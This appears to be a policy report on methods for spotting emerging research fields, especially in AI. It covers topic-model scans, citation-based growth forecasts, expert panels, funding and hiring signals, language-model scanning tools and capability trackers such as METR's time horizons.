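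Javier, Masimore and colleagues (2022), in *A Bibliometric Horizon Scanning Methodology for Identifying Emerging Topics*, set out a complete procedure developed partly for the US Office of Naval Research. They began by collecting the titles and abstracts of 11.5 million publications, 1.4 million patents and 0.9 million grants from 2014 to 2018. These documents appear at different points in a project, since a grant comes before the research it pays for, while a patent office may take years to approve a patent on the result.

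A program then sorted the text into 10,000 topics using a method called latent Dirichlet allocation. The method treats a topic as a list of words that tend to occur together, and each document as a mixture of topics. For example, an abstract about finding tumours with neural networks might count as 0.6 of a document on neural networks and 0.4 of a document on cancer imaging. The program adjusts the word lists and mixtures until they fit the text well, so nobody has to name the topics in advance.

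The next step is to measure growth. Javier and colleagues assume that each topic grows or shrinks by a constant percentage a year:

*N* = *N*0 × exp(*kt*)

where *N* is the number of documents in a given year, *N*0 is the number in the first year, *t* is the number of years since then and *k* is a constant that the analyst fits to the data. The expression exp(*kt*) means 2.718 raised to the power *kt*. The growth rate is then

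annual growth = exp(*k*) − 1

Suppose the yearly counts for a topic are 40, 52, 68, 88 and 114. The best-fitting curve has a *k* of about 0.26, which means the topic is growing by about 30 per cent a year. A simpler formula uses only the first and last counts, so an odd count in either year can distort the result. If the first count had been 50, the simpler formula would give 23 per cent, while a fit to all five years would give about 26. The fit also shows how far the counts are from the curve, which helps the analyst spot erratic topics.

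Javier and colleagues also measured who specialises in each topic. The location quotient compares an actor, such as a country or a company, with its usual share of research:

location quotient = (actor's share of the work on the topic) / (actor's share of all work)

Suppose 45 of the latest 114 papers on a topic come from a country that publishes 25 per cent of all papers. Its share of the topic is 39.5 per cent, so its quotient is 0.395 / 0.25, or 1.58. The quotient measures focus rather than volume, so a small country with 2 per cent of all papers and only six of the 114 would have a higher quotient, 2.6. Quotients based on so few papers are unreliable, since two more of the 114 would raise the small country's quotient to 3.5.

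Finally, analysts read sample documents from the 200 fastest-growing topics and gave each topic a name. They also looked for topics to throw out, which they could not have told apart from new fields of science by growth figures alone. One consisted of Indonesian words and was growing by 65 per cent a year. Another mixed "dock", "station" and "fenugreek". A topic on Syrian refugees was real but had nothing to do with technology.

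### What the scan found

Leaving out the most extreme cases, topics grew by an average of 3.5 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. The invented topic grew by 30 per cent a year, nearly seven standard deviations above that average, so it would easily have reached the top 200.

Eight of the ten fastest-growing topics concerned neural networks, machine learning or machine vision. Three of these were about deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and grew by 77 to 89 per cent a year. Blockchain grew fastest, at 106 per cent, and a type of solar cell was tenth, at 51 per cent.

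The scan can evidently detect a boom, but this one was already well known, because neural networks had won the ImageNet contest two years before the first document in the data. A harder test would be to run the scan on documents from 2007 to 2011 and see whether neural networks stood out.

To find less well-known topics, Javier and colleagues looked at the smallest of the 200. Several were medical, including bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic that doctors have used for decades. The researchers concede that it may not be an emerging field, and that specialists would have to find out why the number of papers about it was increasing. They present the scan as a way to decide what experts should read.

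That modesty is justified, because only 1,132 of the 10,000 topics fitted the growth curve well by the study's own criteria. Each curve was fitted to only five yearly counts, and the growth of real topics speeds up and levels off. A topic with a growth rate of 30 per cent is worth some reading, but that rate is a poor basis for predicting how many papers there will be in ten years.

Very small fields may not show up. The program sorted 14 million documents into 10,000 topics, an average of 1,400 each, and ignored terms that occurred fewer than 37 times. It could easily have dropped the most distinctive term in the ministry's four papers on a cheaper training method before the sorting began. It would then have counted those papers towards a large topic such as image recognition.

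Scans that rank fields by growth also miss small fields that aren't growing. *Emerging and established topics in drone research* (2026) uses a scheme that calls such fields latent signals and separates them from weak signals, which are small but growing quickly. Neural networks would probably have been classed as latent around 2000. To find fields like that, an analyst needs a list of abandoned approaches and the reasons they were abandoned.

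### Predicting growth from citations

A government cannot tell from a field's growth over the past five years what will happen in the next three. In *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) tried to predict future growth. They grouped papers by citation instead of by vocabulary, because researchers working on the same problem tend to cite one another. They made two maps of science, one using papers up to 2012 and the other using papers up to 2018, each with about 100,000 of these clusters.

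A cluster's growth counted as exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8 per cent a year, measured from its previous peak to a date three years after the forecast. Using shares removes the effect of general growth in publishing. The threshold is fairly low, since 8 per cent a year compounds to only 26 per cent over three years.

The forecast is a score with four parts:

score = 0.473 × *recency* + 0.292 × *stage* + 0.113 × *journals* + 0.100 × *references*

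*Recency* is high when most of the cluster's papers are new, and *stage* is high when its share of world papers has just reached a peak. *Journals* counts papers in the 250 leading journals. *References* measures whether the cluster's papers have started citing newer work. Each part is measured in standard deviations above the average. In 2014, for example, a cluster on software-defined networks had values of 5.03, 3.47, 3.12 and 0.54, which gave it a score of 3.80, the highest in computing. It then grew by 46 per cent a year.

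Recency contributed 2.38 of those 3.80 points, so the score mostly predicts that growing clusters will keep growing. *References*, the part designed to detect an old field with a new discovery, as neural networks were in 2012, has the smallest weight. The *journals* part may even lower a neglected field's score if leading journals reject its papers.

### The FUSE benchmark

Klavans and colleagues judged their forecasts by a standard from FUSE, a programme run from 2011 to 2017 by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. FUSE tried to detect emerging technologies automatically from papers and patents. Murdick was its first manager.

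The standard uses two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged topics that do grow, and *recall* is the share of growing topics that the method flagged. After consulting likely users, FUSE settled on 33 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall as the least that would be useful to an analyst. The critical success index, which weather forecasters use for rare events such as storms, combines the two:

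index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

If 100 topics take off and a list of 150 includes 50 of them, the list has 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses. The index is 50 / 200, or 25 per cent, which is the FUSE benchmark.

The forecasts met the benchmark in six of nine major fields of science. They did worst in the social sciences and in research on sustainability. In computing, 172 of 3,261 clusters on the earlier map grew exceptionally after 2014. The score flagged 258 clusters, of which 111 grew exceptionally, giving a precision of 43 per cent and a recall of 65 per cent.

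Within computing, ten of eleven disciplines met the benchmark, but this result comes from the later map. The program that drew that map grouped papers using citations made after 2014, so a forecaster in 2014 could not have had the same clusters. On the earlier map, which did not have this problem, nine of the eleven passed, some narrowly. Operations research had only six fast-growing clusters, and the score identified three of them; with two, the discipline would have failed.

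Klavans and colleagues also set the length of each list at one and a half times the number of clusters that actually grew. This made comparison with the benchmark easy, but real forecasters can't know that number in advance.

A bigger problem for finding neglected fields is that these results exclude clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year. With those clusters included, neither map reached 25 per cent in any year, partly because a cluster that grows from five papers to seven in three years already counts as exceptional. New fields start small, so the method works worst on the fields where an early warning would be most valuable.

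The individual forecasts show the same weakness. Eight of the top ten computing clusters for 2014 did grow exceptionally, but most were about mobile phones and networks. None concerned neural networks, although the ImageNet result had come two years earlier. The top ten AI forecasts for 2018 included "word embedding" and "image captioning" but no cluster labelled as language models, although OpenAI released GPT that year.

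### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Klavans and colleagues found exceptional growth in only about 1.5 per cent of clusters with at least 20 papers. If a ministry scanned 10,000 clusters, of which 150 would take off, a detector that caught 80 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would correctly flag 120 clusters and wrongly flag about 490.

| | Will take off | Will not | Total |
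|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 493 | 613 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,357 | 9,387 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Only 120 of the 613 flags are correct, a precision of 20 per cent. The detector wrongly flags just 5 per cent of ordinary clusters, but there are so many of them that these false flags outnumber all the clusters that do take off. If half of the 10,000 clusters were going to take off, the same detector would have a precision of 94 per cent.

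The detector classifies 9,477 of the 10,000 clusters correctly, so a seller could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 98.5 per cent accurate. An official who is offered such a tool should ask for its precision, its recall and the share of all topics that grew.

Growth is also only a proxy for importance. If one in ten of the growing clusters would upset a government plan, only 12 of the 613 flags (2 per cent) identify something the ministry needs to know.

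### The Map of Science

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University funded the study by Klavans and colleagues, then applied their method to a larger collection of documents. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) identified 600 large clusters on AI and predicted that 161 of them would grow extremely fast between May 2020 and May 2023.

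CSET later built this kind of forecast into the Map of Science, a free website run by its Emerging Technology Observatory. The observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10 per cent of the clusters the model flagged grew as predicted. If that rate applied to the 161 AI clusters, about 16 forecasts were right. At half a day per cluster, an analyst would have needed 16 working weeks to read about them all.

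The 10 per cent success rate is more than six times what random choice would achieve at the 1.5 per cent base rate Klavans and colleagues found among larger clusters. But in the data for the Observatory's new model, nearly 9 per cent of clusters grow that fast, and by that standard the old forecasts were hardly better than chance. The drop from 43 per cent in the computing test probably has several causes, including different documents, the pandemic's effect on publishing and list lengths that were no longer set with hindsight.

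The Observatory has replaced the four-part score with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, such as its age and the number of countries involved. It reports much better predictions on clusters held out of training. However, those clusters came from the same years as the training data, so the test does not show how well the network will predict in years with different conditions. The network is also harder to explain, which matters when an analyst has to tell a sceptical minister why a field is on the list.

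The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that grouping papers by citations alone had put some unrelated subjects together. Since December 2025, the Observatory has also used the wording of titles and abstracts to group papers. The Map now has about 92,000 clusters, and a language model writes a title and summary for each. The Observatory is preparing a similar map of patents.

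An analyst can use the Map to list AI clusters with high recent growth, see which organisations publish in them and find their central papers. It is much less suited to finding new fields. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the cluster data describes two rules that make the clusters stable. Papers help to form a cluster only if they are more than 1,000 days old, and the program dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 documents into neighbouring clusters.

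In the ministry's case, the rival's full-sized system appeared 41 months after the first paper on the new training method. The method would have had its own cluster by then only if researchers had published 50 papers on it within eight months of the first. The early papers would instead have joined an existing cluster, probably one on training neural networks. An analyst could still have found them by reading the newest papers in that cluster.

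### Newer prediction methods

Khanbayov and Kurban also searched their collection of conference papers for signs that a topic was about to surge. They fixed four criteria using data from 2017 to 2021, then tested how well these predicted which topics would surge between 2023 and 2025. Of the topics that met the criteria, 27 per cent surged (the precision), twice the 13.5 per cent rate for all topics. They included 63 per cent of all the topics that surged (the recall). This is a fairer test than most because the criteria were set without data from the later years.

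Their forecasts for 2026 to 2028 include reasoning models, AI agents and world models, which investors and journalists already follow closely. The method also looks for sudden jumps in the number of papers on a topic. Papers on reinforcement learning increased steadily over the whole period, with no sudden jump, yet reinforcement learning was half of what made reasoning models possible. Counting the papers on each topic separately does not show that two topics are about to combine.

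The most careful comparison of simple methods is Gracia (2026), *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, which tested them on 40 million records from the medical database PubMed. Each method picked 20 topics a year for six years. A pick succeeded if the number of papers published on the topic each year tripled within three years and reached at least 100. Only 1.4 per cent of topics met this standard. A pick failed if the yearly number of papers fell by 30 per cent.

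Choosing the largest topics produced no successes, while choosing the fastest-growing ones produced 22 successes and 47 failures. Random choice would have produced about two successes and ten failures. Fast-growing topics were more likely than randomly chosen ones both to keep growing and to collapse, presumably because many spikes are brief. Burst detection, which looks for a lasting shift from a normal publication rate to a higher one, did better, with 45 successes and 10 failures.

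Gracia's own detector scored 85 and three. The score is weak evidence because his company, Loxyn, developed the detector when the results for those six years were already known, and keeps its workings secret for commercial reasons. He has also committed himself to new lists of predictions, with digital fingerprints that prevent later changes. The predictions are due to be judged in 2029 and 2030.

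| Method | Share of all topics that grew | Share of flagged topics that grew | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part citation score, computing clusters in 2014 | 5% | 43% | List length set with hindsight; small clusters left out |
| Earlier forecasts in the Map of Science | Up to 9% | About 10% | Since replaced |
| Four warning signs, AI conferences | 13.5% | 27% | Current picks are already famous |
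| Fastest recent growth, medicine | 1.4% | 18% | 39% of picks shrank sharply |
| Burst detection, medicine | 1.4% | 38% | Not tested on AI |
| Loxyn's detector, medicine | 1.4% | 71% | Secret, and developed on the same years |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable, because tripling in three years requires much faster growth than 8 per cent a year.

Gracia looked for published checks on past lists and found none from any commercial provider or public foresight programme. The Observatory's admission about its 10 per cent is close to an exception. Klavans and colleagues had said they would score their 2018 forecasts once data for 2021 were available, but Gracia could not find the results. A ministry that buys a scanning service could keep every list it receives and check each one three years later.

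Gracia also describes AUGUR, a method that tries to find topics before they have a name. It looks for established topics whose researchers have started to work together at an increasing pace. On computer science topics that appeared between 2000 and 2011, its precision reached 86 per cent in the earlier years but was lower in the later ones. AUGUR may suit AI better than counting papers on one topic, because it looks for topics that are about to combine.

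### Publication lag

The latest year in a database is always incomplete. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Map of Science advises caution with the last one or two years. The research dashboard described in its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* still ended with 2024 after its latest update. Preprint websites shorten the delay, but the counts also need time to build up. One year of rapid growth could be chance, so an analyst usually wants at least three.

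Delays in adding papers to a database can also make a growing field appear to shrink. If the database had so far added only 80 of the 114 papers in the invented topic's last count, the topic would seem to have shrunk by 9 per cent when it had grown by 30 per cent. To avoid this, analysts can compare each month's count with the count for the same month a year earlier, taken after the same delay.

### New names for old subjects

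When a topic's name changes, a program that counts words may record one field as dying and another as appearing. For example, researchers who had worked on "multilayer neural networks" later wrote about "deep learning". CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* warns that keyword searches take a lot of time to maintain and may become outdated.

Gracia also found the reverse problem, where one name covers different things. "SOF" can stand for the hepatitis drug sofosbuvir or for a fluid used to grow embryos. In one early set of 34 records supposedly about the drug, 26 were about something else. He recommends reading the oldest papers under any label, because papers written decades before an invention cannot be about it.

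Citations are less sensitive to names, since researchers usually cite earlier work even if it used different terms. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) treats an area as emerging only if its main keyword is common and growing and the related keywords are becoming closer in meaning. A short-lived mix of unrelated papers would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

### Fashion

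Researchers write more papers about a subject when it attracts grants, jobs and publicity. Blockchain was the fastest-growing topic in the scan by Javier and colleagues, but the navy could not judge from its growth rate alone whether the technology would be useful.

Gracia tested whether early growth in papers predicts success, using 125 drug molecules, 16 of which had been abandoned. The strength of the early surge was no better than chance at separating the abandoned drugs from the others. Growth shows that researchers are interested in an AI method, but finding out whether it works requires examining the results and, ideally, repeating them.

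### Research that never appears

The Map of Science includes only research that has been made public and leaves out papers available only in Chinese journals. CSET's 2021 data included a large Chinese database that is not among the current sources. Keyword searches of Chinese papers can fill part of this gap.

Company secrecy is harder to deal with. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Red-hot topics in AI research* describes AI research as remarkably open but notes that parts of this culture may be starting to change. Counting papers could not have revealed the results that OpenAI held back until it announced o1, so signs from inside closed companies have to come from other sources.

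Secrecy can also make a promising field appear to shrink. Suppose a company hires the 20 most productive researchers on the ministry's training method and stops them from publishing. The number of papers falls, and the scan drops the method from its list just as the work becomes serious. Analysts should find out why a productive group has stopped publishing before they lower the field's ranking.

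## Using expert panels, funding records and language models to find early signs

An expert panel can collect knowledge that paper counts and keyword searches miss. When a productive research group stops publishing, people in the same field often know why. They also hear about results before publication and can describe ideas that have no agreed name yet.

In an ordinary meeting, people tend to agree with the most senior or confident person. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, reduces this problem by having members score privately, learn what the others think, and score privately again. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence in their guide to scanning methods that Delphi produces better group judgements and forecasts than traditional meetings.

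### How a structured scan works

The conservation scientist William Sutherland and his collaborators have used a version of the Delphi method every year since 2009 to look for issues that could affect wildlife. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) describes the latest round, which cut 96 proposals to 15. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes a scan that used the same procedure in a field closer to AI. A ministry could adapt this method as follows.

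The organisers start by recruiting about 25 people. The conservation panel had 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers, and the bioengineering panel also included people from industry and security. An AI panel might have five members who work on language models and 20 from other areas, such as robotics, chip design, neuroscience and fields that most researchers have abandoned. Members also ask their contacts for ideas. The conservation panel consulted an estimated 700 people, but its organisers claim only that more than 10 per cent of them came from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. An AI panel with that balance could easily miss work in China.

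Each member then submits two to five short proposals, and the organisers remove the names. The proposals need to be about equally broad, because broad subjects tend to score higher than specific ones and are usually well known already. The bioengineering organisers sent members one example written at five levels of detail and asked them to aim for the middle. In AI, "training methods that need a hundredth of the computation on small image tests" is about right, while "new ways to train neural networks" would be too broad and one result from one paper would be too narrow.

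Members privately score every proposal from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and possible impact, and note whether they had heard of it. The conservation organisers sent out the list in three different orders, because people get tired towards the end. Some members also mark more generously than others. The bioengineering organisers corrected for this with a standard score:

*z* = (score − member's average score) / standard deviation of that member's scores

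Suppose a strict member averages 300, a generous one averages 700, and both have a standard deviation of 100. If the strict member gives a proposal 500 and the generous one gives it 800, their standard scores are 2 and 1, so the strict member's lower mark is the stronger recommendation.

The organisers next draw up a shortlist. Wintle and colleagues have found that panels tend to favour well-known issues even when the aim is to find new ones. The conservation organisers therefore treated a proposal as too familiar if more than 55 per cent of panel members had heard of it. The same rule would probably exclude world models from an AI shortlist.

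Two or three members then investigate each shortlisted proposal. These members did not submit the proposal and usually do not specialize in its subject, so they have less reason to defend it. The conservation panel discussed 35 proposals at a workshop in September 2025, scored them privately again, and published the 15 with the best median ranks.

A ministry should also keep the rejected proposals and their scores, because it needs them to count a panel's misses. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field has no standard guidance for reporting how scanners find, select and rank items.

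### Keeping an item that only one member knows

Averaging the panel's scores can remove the neglected research that the scan is meant to find. Suppose a panel of five can shortlist three items, and only its neuroscientist knows the four papers on the ministry's cheaper training method. If the other four members give the method low scores because they haven't heard of it, its average may be too low for the shortlist, even if the neuroscientist scores it highly.

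| Item | Robotics | Language models | Chips | Economics | Neuroscience | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 700 | 650 | 600 | 700 | 500 | 630 | 650 |
| Diffusion language models | 600 | 750 | 700 | 500 | 300 | 570 | 600 |
| Optical chips | 500 | 400 | 800 | 450 | 400 | 510 | 450 |
| Cheaper training method | 150 | 200 | 250 | 100 | 950 | 330 | 200 |

The training method ranks last. Four members gave it low scores because they knew nothing about it, but averaging gives those scores the same weight as if the members had examined the method and found it unimportant. The median is even less sensitive to the score from the neuroscientist, the one member who knows the subject. It would be 200 whether that score were 250 or 1,000.

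The disagreement still shows in the spread of the scores, which have a standard deviation of 314 for the training method and 75 to 160 for the other three items. The organisers could set aside any item that has a standard deviation above 200 and that most members had not heard of, and ask its supporter to explain it. They could also let members leave a score blank.

Both real panels dealt with this more simply by letting members rescue items that were about to be dropped. The conservation panel kept one item this way, and the bioengineering panel kept two and added another later. An AI panel might limit each member to one rescue, because specialists often overrate their own field.

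If the neuroscientist rescues the training method, two colleagues read the papers before the workshop. If they find that an unconnected group has repeated the result, the second scores might be 400, 500, 600, 400 and 850. The average would rise to 550, putting the method ahead of optical chips if the other scores stay the same. If they find instead that the method fails on larger pictures, the panel can drop it for a good reason after only a few hours' work.

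### How expert scans have fared

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019, *Ten years on*) revisited the 15 issues in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010). They reviewed the research on each issue, counted scientific and news articles about it from before and after the scan, and scored how much the issue's importance had changed. Five issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged.

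Five of the 15 issues were clear successes, a precision of 33 per cent, which rises to 73 per cent if the moderate cases are counted. The FUSE benchmark for automatic methods is also 33 per cent, but the two standards of success are too different for a direct comparison. Nobody checked how 15 conservation issues chosen at random would have done. Eight of the review's nine authors had also helped to write the original list, so they were partly judging their own work.

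The panel identified issues that were new to many of the people it wanted to warn. In a 2010 survey of 12 conservation organisations, 77 per cent of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54 per cent had not heard of synthetic meat. The United States banned plastic microbeads from rinse-off cosmetics in December 2015, almost six years after the panel published its list. Nobody can tell whether the list contributed to that decision, and Sutherland's group does not claim that it did.

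The main gap in the evidence is on issues that panels failed to flag, and Wintle and colleagues call for research on those that later became important. Health agencies can follow up their warnings more easily because new treatments go through a formal appraisal. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* tracks the topics that England's scanning centre sent for appraisal between April 2017 and October 2021. A similar record for AI would have to include advances that no scan had listed.

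Vague items make a panel's foresight look better than it was. The conservation scan for 2016 included artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their review ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues describe rapid development, but their examples include software that identifies species and sorts recordings. This software is useful to ecologists but is nothing like superintelligence. A panel can avoid the problem by stating, when it publishes an item, what would count as success or failure.

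A yearly scan is also slow for AI. Strong public evidence that DeepSeek could build a reasoning model appeared only two months before R1, so an annual panel could have met too early to see it. A smaller group could check the existing list every month and leave the full search for new items to the yearly panel.

### Money, jobs, chips and government calls

The most useful sign of a change may be a transaction rather than research. Australian officials use an online scanning system called IBIS to collect news about animal and plant diseases. Wintle and colleagues describe how IBIS found a report of a herpes virus at a British oyster farm. The farm had bought used equipment from a French farm hit by the disease, and further searching showed that other ruined businesses were selling their equipment abroad. Australia then began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. In AI,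 the comparable transactions are investments, hiring, chip orders and research contracts.

*Funding rounds* can show that investors have seen private results. American companies that sell shares privately usually have to file a short notice with the securities regulator within 15 days of the first sale. The notice names the directors and the amount but does not describe the technology. The amount may also reflect the founders' fame or a fashion among investors, such as the one for world models. Work inside a university or a company as large as Google needs no funding round, so it does not appear in these records.

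Hiring can reveal a company's direction before it has any results. For example, Noam Brown joined OpenAI 14 months before the company previewed o1. His move looks like a clear sign in hindsight, but a single hire is weak evidence because researchers often change jobs for better pay or a shorter commute, and a company may later cancel the project it hired someone for. The evidence is better when one company hires several specialists from the same small field, such as 10 of its 60 active researchers in a year.

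*Chip designs* give a longer warning because a new chip takes years to develop. Programmers often add support for an unreleased chip to public software projects, where analysts can see which calculations the chip is meant to speed up. But many chips fail commercially, and analysts can't use this method to detect approaches that run on ordinary graphics chips.

The conservation panel's list for 2026 includes optical chips, which calculate or move data with light. An AI panel might also want to follow them. In a laboratory test, one optical neural network processed radio signals in less than a microsecond, about 100 times as fast as the best digital alternatives. Sutherland and colleagues expect optical chips for the next generation of mobile networks to reach the market within a few years. Phone companies might then pay for the development of hardware that AI researchers later adopt, as video-game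 players did with graphics chips.

*Government calls* for research proposals come even earlier than grants and are most informative when one agency dominates a field. According to Wintle and colleagues' bioengineering study, the American defence research agency DARPA spent $110 million on synthetic biology in 2014, almost 60 per cent of that year's US funding. Anyone who read DARPA's calls would have known what most of the money was for. In AI, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a programme of about £42 million that aims to cut the cost of AI hardware a thousandfold. Calls show what officials hope to get, which may be impossible, and agencies don't publish calls for secret programmes.

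These signs are more convincing in combination. When a company receives a large investment, hires chip designers and orders prototypes, fashion alone is unlikely to be the reason. But an analyst has to check that the signs are independent, since one press release can lead to a funding story, many job applications and a dozen news articles.

### Inside companies that do not publish

Funding, hiring and chip orders can suggest what a closed company is working on, but they rarely show how well the work is going. Before OpenAI released o1, for example, these records could not have shown that its results kept improving with more computation. Companies also conceal their failures, so an analyst may keep watching an approach that the company abandoned a year ago.

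Outside evaluators working inside the companies could fill part of this gap. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to having them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. In early October it was unclear whether any evaluator had started work under these pledges. A ministry should not rely on these evaluators for warnings until the companies say who they are, what they can see and whom they may tell.

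The last condition matters most for horizon scanning. An evaluator who checks a model for dangerous abilities may have no reason to look at an early experiment with a new training method, and a confidentiality agreement could stop the evaluator from reporting it. Governments could ask for permission to receive a few specified facts, such as that a company has matched an existing model's performance with a tenth of the computation. Even then, evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would mostly see research on language models, and they would learn nothing about a small company in another country that had made no such promise.

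### Language models as scanning tools

Many professionals already use AI for scanning. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries. Two thirds used AI in their work, and 60 per cent of those users, about 67 people, used it for horizon scanning. Saving time was mentioned as a benefit by 39 per cent of users, though those at the most basic level put the saving at only about 10 to 15 per cent.

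Respondents' most common reservation, at 30 per cent, was that AI output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Some also said AI struggled to identify unknown or low-probability signals, which a scan for neglected research most needs to find. The survey recorded opinions from three professional networks and did not check whether people who used AI found more of the developments that later mattered.

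Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), who work at England's health-scanning centre, provide better evidence in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*. They built two free programs. SCANAR sends many searches to Google News and combines the results. AIDOC sorts documents so that the analyst reads the most promising first. Each time the analyst marks relevant documents, the program moves similar ones to the top.

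The team tested AIDOC by replaying 12 finished scans, for which an analyst had already judged every document. They measured

work saved = share of the pile still unread when the analyst has found 95 per cent of the relevant documents − 5 percentage points

If an analyst has to read 300 of 1,000 documents to find 95 per cent of the relevant ones, 70 per cent are left unread, and the work saved is 70 − 5, or 65 per cent. The five points are subtracted because someone reading in random order would also, on average, have 5 per cent of the documents left after finding 95 per cent of the relevant ones.

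Schmidt and colleagues put the theoretical saving at around 65 per cent. The basic version saved an average of 42 per cent across the 12 scans and four collections from medical reviews, but only about 30 per cent on the 12 scans alone. An analyst would save less in practice, because they can't know how many relevant documents remain unread. With a statistical rule for deciding when to stop, the saving fell to about 20 per cent.

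The savings also varied widely around the averages. On 1,727 clinical-trial records about AI technologies, the basic version saved 56 per cent, and a version that added a language model's yes-or-no classification of each record saved 76 per cent. On 1,262 news articles about quantum technologies, the basic version saved 0.3 per cent. After reading half of those articles, an analyst would have found 53 per cent of the relevant ones, compared with 50 per cent if the articles had been in random order. A broad search through news about new technology is much closer to what the ministry wants than a search through trial records.

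The test also treated one analyst's decisions as correct. A program that learns to copy those decisions will overlook whatever the analyst tends to overlook, without lowering its score.

### Do these tools favour what is already popular?

Language models tend to repeat the dominant view in their training data, so one used for scanning may recommend topics that people already discuss widely. Sorting tools can have the same bias because their designers choose what they rank first.

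SCANAR ranks an article by how high it appeared in Google's results, and then by how many of the analyst's searches returned it. An article on an obscure training method that appears once, on the seventh page, goes near the bottom. AIDOC turns each document into a long list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the length of list *a* when drawn as an arrow. Imagine lists of just two numbers, for how much a document concerns language models and how much it concerns brain-inspired chips. If the analyst has accepted a document at (0.9, 0.1), a new one at (0.8, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.99, and one at (0.1, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.22. The document on chips will come late in the pile however important it is. An analyst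 can reduce this bias by starting a separate search for each neglected field, using a relevant paper from that field as the example.

The evidence on chatbots is thinner. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, review possible uses of AI at each stage of a scan and advise people to check everything it produces. In 2024 they asked Microsoft's Copilot which types of weak signal might warn of a disease outbreak, and it listed standard sources such as hospital visits, social media and dying birds. When they asked instead which signals might predict a disease's spread beyond the first outbreak, it gave practically the same answer. This fits the worry about popular ideas, but it was only one exchange, with a chatbot that is now old.

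While preparing for the workshop for the 2026 conservation scan, the organisers discovered that two proposals had been prepared with generative AI. The panel examined these more strictly than the others, and neither reached the final 15. That proves very little, because two proposals picked at random from a shortlist of 35 would both miss the top 15 about a third of the time.

A ministry could run a better test in a week. An analyst would mix 20 sound papers from 20 neglected fields into 2,000 recent AI papers and ask a language model to rank them all by possible importance. If the model had no preference, about 10 of the 20 would land in the top half. The chance of four or fewer landing there by luck is less than 1 per cent, so a result that low would be good evidence of bias against neglected fields. The analyst could then repeat the test with different instructions, such as telling the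 model to ignore citation counts, and keep the version that ranks the fewest of the 20 in the bottom half.

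## Measuring progress in different subfields with tests

Finding out whether a method works requires testing it, because counts of papers and funding don't measure that. A capability test gives a system a fixed set of tasks and measures how well it does them, and anyone who doubts the result can run the test again.

A robot that completes 45 per cent of a fixed set of kitchen jobs has a *level* of 45 per cent. The *slope* is how fast the level changes. A robot that went from 20 per cent two years ago to 30 per cent last year is a more urgent concern for a labour planner than one that has stayed at 45 per cent for five years. The *ceiling* is the highest score the test can register. Near the ceiling, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent barely shows on a chart, although it halves the number of failures.

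*Cost* affects whether anyone will use the ability, since few people would pay £500 for the computing to load one dishwasher. *Test conditions* include the number of attempts, the tools available and any human help. If these change, the score can jump even though the robot is the same.

### What the main trackers cover

The best-known tracker is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. For most of them, it paid professionals to do the work and timed them. It then runs each AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm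 of the task's length. One way to write it is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

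A system with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others, rather than succeeding half the time on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May the strongest models were reaching the test's ceiling, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A ministry therefore could not use a flat line above that point to judge whether progress had slowed.

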